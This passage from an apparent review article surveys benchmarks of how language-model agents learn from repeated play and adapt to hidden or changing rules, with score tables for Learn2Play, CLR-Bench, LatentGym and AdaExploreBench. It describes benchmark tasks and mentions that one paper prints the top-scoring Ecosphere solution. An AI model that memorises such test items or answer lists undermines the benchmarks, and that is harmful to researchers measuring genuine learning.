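| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | +23.8 | +5.88 | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | +21.3 | +5.13 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | +25.2 | +6.30 | 72.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | +9.2 | +1.83 | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | +27.1 | +6.59 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
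| Claude Opus 5, full records | +11.4 | +2.87 | 60.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory | −5.1 | −1.08 | 53.4 | 36.6 |
| Kimi K3, full records | +16.9 | +4.69 | 63.3 | 48.0 |
| Kimi K3, no memory | +0.3 | +0.42 | 54.7 | 31.9 |

Among the models tested with OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and mean scores, and Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain. Qwen's lead in gain is small compared with the variation between runs, so it could easily be chance. The harness made a bigger difference, with Opus 5 doing better in Claude Code than Opus 5.5 did in OpenCode. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) raised them by changing one instruction.

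The most important control is the agents without memory, which could remember the current attempt but forgot it before the next one. If later attempts were easier for some other reason, these agents would have improved too, but Kimi K3 gained only 0.3 points and Opus 5 lost 5.1. Keeping full records produced a higher learning gain than having no memory, by 16.6 points for Kimi and 16.5 for Opus. This is good evidence that the agents with records used information from earlier attempts.

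Peak scores alone would have been misleading because they reflect only an agent's luckiest attempt. The two agents without memory peaked above 50, although their mean scores were between 30 and 40.

The same control shows how unfamiliar each game is. Without memory, Opus 5 averaged 15.2 in SynergyCorp, where common sense is a poor guide, but 90.3 in Lost and Found. In that game, the player returns lost property without revealing private details that a false claimant could repeat. Its exact rules may be new, but careful questioning is familiar, and the agent had little left to learn.

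The other rules may also become familiar to later models, because Li and colleagues describe them in detail. For Ecosphere, a game about stocking a sealed habitat, they print the list of plants and animals that achieves the top score. A model that had memorised this list should score well from its first attempt, even if it kept no memory between attempts.

### Full records or summarised lessons

Li and colleagues compared letting an agent carry forward complete records of its play with four methods that draw lessons from that play. Reflexion writes down lessons after each attempt, ReasoningBank collects reusable pieces of reasoning, EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions, and Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures from successful attempts.

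With Kimi K3, full records had the highest peak, gain and slope, and tied with EvoTest for the highest mean. Summaries can turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In a run of GemForge with Opus 5, the agent combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. EvoTest then added an instruction never to combine gems of that level or higher, which ruled out untested combinations that would have worked.

But full records were not clearly better with Opus 5. Their gain was 11.4 points, slightly less than ReasoningBank's 12.3 and Reflexion's 11.6, and EvoTest had a higher peak and mean. The GemForge run shows how a summary can do harm, but one run can't show how often this happens. *S3Gym* (2026), which also compares full histories with summaries, found that improvement varied greatly between tasks and often did not transfer.

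Agent Workflow Memory was consistently weak. It raised Kimi's score by 4.8 points and Opus's by 0.7, but lowered GPT-5 Mini's by 2.9. It ignores failed attempts, which often contain the most useful evidence in games with hidden rules.

### What survives reshuffling

An agent can improve by memorising a sequence of moves as long as the game stays the same. To find out how much agents relied on this, Li and colleagues had them play each of the ten reshuffled games ten times in two versions. One version repeated the same situation, and the other changed the situation each time but kept the rule.

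Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when nothing changed, at 4.90 points per attempt, but by only 2.23 with reshuffling. Opus 5's slope fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster with reshuffling, though its comparison covers only nine of the games. An Opus 5 agent without memory had slopes just below zero in both versions, so the changing situations alone did not create a trend.

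SynergyCorp shows what the stronger agents carried over from earlier attempts. The player has 30 actions to please a series of bosses, and the objects on each boss's desk indicate which actions that boss likes. Three agents started their tenth attempt from the same situation. Opus 5 had learned what the objects meant, so it often chose a good action immediately, and it scored 137 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each new boss and scored 84, while Sonnet 5 used several and scored 67. All three agents adapted, but only Opus 5 used a general rule it had learned earlier.

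In one run of Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini carried over a bad strategy between attempts. In three of its five attempts, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the menus changed and the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position.

### The best player in each game

Li and colleagues also recruited college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game, and report that the best human players reached higher peaks than any agent. The human peak was 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the best agent. To calculate the human figure, the researchers took the highest student peak in each game and averaged these across games, so it combines results from more than one student.

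This selection favours lucky players. In the button room, a player who presses at random has about a 10% chance of scoring at least 3 out of 5, but if 25 people pressed at random, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of them would score that high. The agents' figures are averages over all their runs. Opus 5.5 with OpenCode had a higher mean score than the selected players, at 61.0 against 53.5. The averages over all the students were much lower, with a peak of 43.6, a mean of 31.2 and a learning gain of 10.4 points.

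The researchers suggest that people explore more than agents do. In the games that repeat exactly, the top three human players changed their moves more between attempts than the agents did. After a drop in score, these players set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. This evidence is also weak, because players chosen for their high peak scores are more likely to have set a personal best. The human figure comes from only 13 recoveries after 39 drops, and the agents in the comparison include those without memory, which couldn't learn from a setback.

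Agents had their own advantage because they could write programs and the students could not. In Model Auditor, where the player has to predict the output of an unknown machine, Opus 5 used algebra to check whether its explanation was the only one that fitted. The two best students tested the machine often at first but not at all in their last attempt.

### Practice at a real board game

Evidence that agents learn from repeated play is recent. The research organisation Epoch AI has models repeatedly play the first part of Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure card-based board game. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives.

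By October, however, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained two to three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In both cases, only the better of the last two playthroughs counts. Agents with two playthroughs therefore have reason to score well immediately, which makes the comparison fairer than measuring a learning gain within one run, where an agent may score badly early on because it is exploring.

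GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply after it found a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card to keep the benchmark from depending on a single trick, although finding the trick through play would also count as adaptation.

### Rules that a model cannot guess

Learn2Play's designers tried to invent unfamiliar rules, but they did not require proof that a model couldn't guess them. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) required this proof before including a rule in their benchmark, CLR-Bench.

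In one of its tasks, the agent writes a program that counts flights on expense claims, but "segments in review queue B8 are not counted". The task gives Lufthansa as an example of an airline in B8. After a wrong answer, the agent learns that Thai Airways is also in B8 and that ITA Airways is not. The hidden rule is that B8 contains the founding members of Star Alliance. The test checks whether the program also excludes flights on founding members the agent hasn't been told about, such as United Airlines, while still counting flights on similar airlines that aren't in B8. As with flipped labels, the agent has to infer the label's meaning from context.

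A candidate rule has to pass four checks with the language model GPT-6-Luna:

1. The model already knows the grouping. Given some feedback and a hint that labels stand for well-known groupings, it can name the grouping and classify at least 80% of the values correctly.
2. The model can't guess the grouping from the label and one example alone.
3. Feedback without the hint helps, but not too much. The model identifies between one-sixth and two-thirds of the members it hasn't seen.
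4. With the feedback and the hint, it classifies at least 80% of the remaining values correctly.

The second check is a no-context baseline for each rule. The certificate applies to GPT-6-Luna, but Qiu and colleagues found that four other models rarely guessed the groupings either. Under the first check, the model already knows every grouping, so success doesn't show that it learned a new one. Identifying Star Alliance from three airlines is task recognition, whereas discovering GemForge's recipes requires learning something new.

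The benchmark has 80 such rules in 20 chains of four. Each chain adds one rule at a time, and earlier rules stay in force. The table shows how often agents solved tests that included unseen members. ACE keeps a list of lessons, while Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its notes after every attempt.

| What the agent keeps | GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1% |
| Full practice record | 13% | 49% |
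| ACE notes | 8% | 59% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet notes | 8% | 60% |
| ACE notes, with the hint | 46% | 68% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet notes, with the hint | 43% | 70% |

GPT-6-Luna mostly wrote lists of exceptions. After the Star Alliance practice task, its ACE notes listed Lufthansa and Thai Airways, with the instruction "Apply membership by the exact airline value, not by name similarity." Such a list is enough to pass the practice tasks, and ACE with Luna passed 95% of them. A benchmark that tested only familiar cases would therefore have made it look like an excellent learner.

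The stronger GPT-6-Sol often wrote down the category instead. When notes from either model named the category or listed its members, the resulting programs left out 89% of the unseen members, compared with 9% when the notes contained only the values from practice. Luna did worse with summaries than with the full record, while Sol did better, so how well summaries work depends on whether the model draws the right conclusion before writing them.

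Qiu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the hint separately. Telling ACE with Luna to work out the category and apply it to every value raised overall accuracy by only 2.5 points, while telling it that each label stands for a well-known named grouping raised accuracy by 19.0 points. Luna could apply a category but failed to identify what kind to look for.

Two members and one non-member are little evidence for a rule, so the exception lists may reflect caution. The researchers tested this by revealing another member from the second practice attempt onwards, so the original list failed. ACE with Luna added the new member to its list but left out the last unseen member only 9.5% of the time, down from 12.0%. With the full practice record in its prompt, the same model improved from 19.5% to 42.0%.

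## LatentGym and AdaExploreBench: shared hidden structure and rules that change

When GPT-6-Luna produced lists of exceptions, it had useful evidence but drew too little from it. Other agents fail because they never collect the evidence, and a low score alone doesn't distinguish the two failures. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of text games that does. Like Learn2Play's reshuffled games, each keeps a hidden rule fixed while the situation changes, but researchers can also adjust each source of difficulty separately.

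### A number game with two answers

In LatentGym, an agent plays ten tasks in a row that share one latent, or hidden rule. In one Hangman sequence, for example, every word ends in "able". The agent's weights stay fixed, but it can read everything that happened in the earlier tasks. The benchmark has seven games, including Wordle, Mastermind and Hangman.

In the number game, the agent has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. In one sequence, the target is always 137 or 793. A binary search that starts at 500 needs ten guesses to find either number. An agent that has noticed the pattern tries one of the two and, if that fails, the other, so it needs 1.5 guesses on average if both come up equally often.

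A correct answer on guess t earns 1 − 0.02t points, so an agent that needs ten guesses earns 0.80, while the informed agent averages 0.97. An agent that never notices the pattern still gets more than four-fifths of the available points, so the number of guesses is a clearer sign of adaptation than the reward.

Researchers can make each search longer by widening the range to 10,000, or make the pattern harder to find by drawing the targets from ten numbers instead of two. They can leave the pattern out of the prompt, hint that there may be one, or describe it. After each task, they can tell the agent only whether it succeeded, or also reveal the answer. They can also change the number of tasks, which determines how much evidence the agent can collect.

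### The hand-over test

Alchemy's ideal observer helped to show whether an agent had failed to find evidence or failed to use it. LatentGym tests this by switching agents partway through a sequence. Agent A plays the first K of N tasks. Agent B then inherits the whole history and plays the rest, where it earns

R(A→B) = r₍K+1₎ + … + r₍N₎,

with r standing for the reward on each task. To compare A and B as explorers, the researchers let each of them hand over to the same agent, C. To compare how well they use evidence, they let each of them take over from C:

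ExploreGain = R(B→C) − R(A→C)

ExploitGain = R(C→B) − R(C→A)

C can be either A or B. Suppose A and B each play the whole sequence alone, and A earns 3 points on the last six tasks while B earns 5. The table shows two possible reasons for the difference.

| | A collects poor evidence | A uses evidence poorly |
|---|---|---|
| A plays throughout | 3 | 3 |
| A hands over to B | 3 | 5 |
| B hands over to A | 5 | 3 |
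| B plays throughout | 5 | 5 |
| ExploreGain of B over A | 2 | 0 |
| ExploitGain of B over A | 0 | 2 |

In the first case, A does as well as B once it has B's history, so A needs to explore better. In the second, even B's history doesn't help A.

When the agents are language models, the second agent may copy a good strategy without working out the pattern behind it, because the history contains the first agent's moves as well as their results. A gain credited to better exploration could therefore come partly from imitation.

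### Three ways to miss a pattern

Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found three kinds of failure.

The first is called adaptation neglect, where the model treats every task as if it had seen no earlier ones. In one sequence, the target was always 592, 781 or 926, and the prompt did not mention a pattern. Claude needed 5, 9, 8, 10, 8, 10, 8, 8, 10 and 5 guesses. The first and last targets were both 781, and Claude took five guesses each time. If it had remembered the three numbers, it could have started with 781, the middle one, and needed at most two guesses.

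The first five tasks had only three different target numbers. That would happen in about one in 40,000 sequences if the targets were spread evenly over the range, so Claude had some reason to expect a pattern. GPT-4o did no better on this sequence even after a hint that there might be a pattern.

In adaptation breakdown, the model looks for a pattern but fails to find it, or finds it and does not act on it. In one game, Gemini had to guess a number between 365 and 10,365. Before the last task, it noted that the previous nine targets had all been between 1,461 and 2,278. It then guessed 5,365, the midpoint of the full range, and took 13 guesses, as many as in the first task. In another game, the best of five coloured buttons alternated between red and purple. Claude noted that these two seemed to alternate but then chose yellow, which had given a reward in three of seven presses, and scored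 nothing.

In the third failure, adaptation miscalibration, the model performs worse when given more information. In one game, the model saw values one at a time and had to stop at the largest. The largest value came first in the first task, second in the second, and so on. GPT-4o scored 5.93 out of 10 with a vague hint, but 2.21 on the same sequence when the prompt described the pattern.

Mittal and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations and ran only five sequences in each condition, so the transcripts are good evidence that the failures occur but not of how often they do. All three models are also well behind the current leading models.

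### Training on whole sequences

Mittal and colleagues then tested whether practice could teach a model to look for patterns. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on sequences of ten tasks, and rewarded it for its total score. The model could earn a higher total by using the early tasks to find the pattern than by only trying to play them well. For comparison, they trained another copy on single tasks. The table shows some of the total rewards, out of a maximum of about 10.

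| Test | Game | Untrained | Trained on single tasks | Trained on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns from training | Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 |
| Patterns from training | Stopping at the largest value | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 |
| Held-out pattern | Number guessing | 2.82 | 4.03 | 6.11 |
| Held-out pattern | Stopping at the largest value | 4.33 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Held-out game | Number guessing | 2.97 | – | 3.57 |
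| Held-out game | Stopping at the largest value | 4.76 | – | 4.84 |

The first two columns of training results don't compare the methods fairly, because each training step gave the sequence model 2,560 tasks to play and the single-task model only 256. The sequence model may have become better at the games just from more practice. Its improvement within a sequence is better evidence. On number guessing with familiar patterns, its reward rose by 75% from the first task to the last, while the single-task model's fell by 11%.

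The hand-over test supports the same conclusion. Mittal and colleagues used versions of both models trained on four games. In number guessing, using the sequence model for the later tasks raised the reward on them by 13% to 30%, depending on when the switch happened and which model had played the earlier tasks. Using it for the earlier tasks added only 0.7% to 17.4%. The smaller gain makes sense because an agent that solves a task learns its target even if it searched inefficiently. In Hangman, using the sequence model for the earlier tasks made the bigger difference, adding 20% to 62%.

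Imitation may account for some of these gains. The untrained model almost tripled its reward on the last two number-guessing tasks when it was given the sequence model's history instead of its own. That history would have contained more correct answers, but also many examples of good play.

It is less clear how far the ability transfers. In number guessing, the held-out pattern confined the targets to a fixed range of 100 numbers. The model had trained on sets of two or three numbers and on targets within a moving range, so the held-out pattern was a new variant of a fairly familiar kind. Across the six games tested with held-out patterns, the sequence model beat the single-task model by 26% on average, though it had no advantage in the stopping game.

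The held-out games are the harder test, and the evidence from them is weak. Mittal and colleagues trained on three games and tested on a fourth, where the model beat the untrained one by 14% on average. This comparison included no single-task model, so the improvement could come from better general play, such as following a text game's rules more reliably. In number guessing, the trained model's reward fell by 9% over the sequence. The untrained model's reward fell by 45%, but if the trained model had learned to learn from earlier tasks, its reward would not be expected to fall.

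Models trained with less help scored higher when tested without the answers. Those told after each task only whether they had succeeded averaged 8.90, while those trained with the answers revealed averaged 8.43, probably because they had come to rely on the answers.

### One error, four new answers

The pattern in LatentGym holds for the whole sequence, so an agent never has to give up a rule that used to work. Psychologists use reversal learning to test that ability. In the simplest version, one of two options is always rewarded and the other never is, until they swap without warning. The first missing reward therefore means that they have swapped. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%, according to *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025).

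*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) used a version that distinguishes inferring a new rule from relearning each answer. The player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $5 or $25. Occasionally, all four correct answers reverse at once.

Suppose the correct answer was "left" for "baf" and "right" for "teq" until the rule reversed. The player answers "left" to "baf" and gets nothing. If "teq" comes next, a player who has inferred the reversal answers "left", although "teq" has not appeared since the change. A player who learns each word separately answers "right", and has to make an error on every word before recovering fully. The second trial after a reversal therefore distinguishes the two kinds of player.

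Zeng and Wang sorted sessions by whether accuracy on that trial was significantly above chance. In the sessions that passed, people were right more than 90% of the time and language models about 80%. The sorting inflates both figures, so the share of sessions that passed is more informative, and it was much lower for language models than for people. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better than open-weight ones, but the commercial models had only 27 sessions in total.

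Fine-tuning on sequences of the same task with other words and orders also helped, raising the share of sessions that the open-weight models passed from 16.2% to 76.1%. A model trained this way has already learned that the answers sometimes reverse together, so it only has to detect when they have. Zeng and Wang also trained the models' internal states to represent the current rule in the same way whichever word was on the screen, without training them to predict any answers. This raised the share from 16.2% to 43.2%, which suggests that the models already had some of the information they needed, but not in a usable form.

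A model that predicts people's choices well may still choose poorly after a reversal, when a different option becomes the better one. Centaur is a language model trained on records of people taking part in psychology experiments, including a reversal task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a game with one reversal, after trial 50. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better option, and in some runs it never switched.

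*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found similar stubbornness in a task without a reversal. At their least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched between two equally good slot machines after only 3% of losses. This did them no harm because the machines were equally good, and one loss from a machine that often fails to pay is weak evidence against it. The same habit would reduce their winnings if the machines had different payout rates and those rates swapped.

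### Card sorting

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, the player matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of correct answers, the matching rule changes without notice. Errors that come from sticking to the old rule are called perseverative, and they are the main sign that a player has trouble abandoning what worked before.

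Results for language models in 2025 varied widely. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was far less accurate than people, and perseverative errors did not become rarer as the models saw more of the new rule. A month later, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) found that visual models were as flexible as people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all its models except DeepSeek outperformed people, but most of their errors were perseverative, while most of people's were not. A model can therefore score higher than people overall and still be worse at switching to a new rule.

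In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) counted a rule as complete after five consecutive correct answers and scored it as five divided by the number of guesses the player took. A player who makes one error and then five correct matches scores 5/6, or 0.83. Eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models could. The best models reached the human range, more easily with written descriptions of the cards than with pictures. Weaker models mostly went wrong after finding the rule, either drifting from it or returning to one they had already ruled out.

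These scores are limited evidence of learning new rules. The test is famous, so a language model's training data probably describes it. The model would then need only task recognition, working out which of three known rules applies. Haznitrama and colleagues also changed the rule after every five correct answers, so a player who notices the pattern can switch before making any error. This is a clever adaptation, but it isn't a response to evidence that the rule has changed.

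### AdaExploreBench

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) combines unannounced rule changes with experiments that the agent has to design, whereas the player in the card test does not choose which cards to see. The agent might, for example, plan production in a factory. For each case, it sees eight numbers, such as the hours of labour an order still needs, and picks one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere. A hidden rule combines only three of the eight numbers into a score, and a higher score calls for a stronger action.

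The rules come from four families. The three relevant numbers in the table are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each has a threshold of zero, and a higher value favours a stronger action.

| Family | How the rule combines the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A weighted sum, b + Σwⱼxⱼ | 0.23, with b = 0 and equal weights of 1/3 |
| Conjunctive | The lowest margin over the threshold | −0.2 |
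| Disjunctive | The highest margin over the threshold | 0.6 |
| Lexicographic | The first number, in a fixed order of priority, that is clearly above or below its threshold | 0.3, if the third number has priority |

The agent reads a description of the four families at the start. It has to find out which one applies, which numbers matter and whether each calls for more intervention or less.

The agent handles 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it can invent up to 16 cases and see how well each of the four actions would do on them. After each batch, it learns what its choices earned. The harness then deletes the finished cases from the agent's context but keeps the earnings and the results from the invented cases, so most of what the agent knows about the rule comes from its own experiments.

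The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. The new rule is in the same family, but it replaces one of the three numbers with a different one and reverses the effect of another. In one factory episode, a rising production rate calls for less intervention before the change and more after it. The agent can detect the change when its earnings drop or when repeating an old probe gives a different result.

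### More probing is not better probing

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 256 episodes. On their scale, random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, with partial credit for nearly optimal actions. They also ran three variants with all the models except Gemini. In one, the rule never changed; in another, the finished cases stayed in the context; and in the third, the agent had to probe before every batch. The table shows the five strongest models.

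| Model | Probes per episode | Standard | No rule change | Finished cases kept | Compulsory probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 67.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 113 | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |

Across seven models, removing the rule change raised scores by 5.3 points on average, and keeping finished cases visible raised them by 10.3. The second result suggests that most of the models could have learned from more evidence than they collected. Qwen3.8-27B was the exception. It probed less than half as much when it could see the finished cases, some of which became misleading once the rule changed.

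Making the agents probe more did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Luna's score fell when it went from 23 probes to 68. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative probes, but they did not measure this directly. LatentGym's hand-over test could measure it by giving one agent the probes another had chosen.

The rule change lowered even the better models' scores. Six of the eight lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, and all six ended the episode 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. GPT-6 Sol seems to have detected that something was wrong, since it made 99 probes per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't. Working out what had changed was harder. In 36% of episodes across all the models, the agent described the relevant numbers and their effects exactly the same way before and after the change.

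Agents identified 33.5% of the replacements and only 10.8% of the reversals. The scoring exaggerates this difference, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the right direction both before and after. But an agent can also miss a reversal despite good evidence, as GPT-6 Sol did in the factory episode. It ran two probes that differed only in whether production was speeding up or slowing down. The results favoured stronger action when production was speeding up, the opposite of the old rule. The agent still chose the strongest action for an order on a line that was slowing sharply, and earned −0.33 when the best choice would have earned 0.5. At the end, it correctly named the number that had entered the rule but gave the old direction for production.

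Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to assumptions that agents fail to challenge. Here the assumption may also have come from pretraining, since it is common sense that a line that is speeding up needs less intervention. The agent would then be like a language model given flipped sentiment labels. Zeng and Wang avoid this problem by using nonsense words. AdaExploreBench's realistic descriptions also let agents guess parts of a rule without probing, and Wang and colleagues report no score for agents restricted to such guesses.
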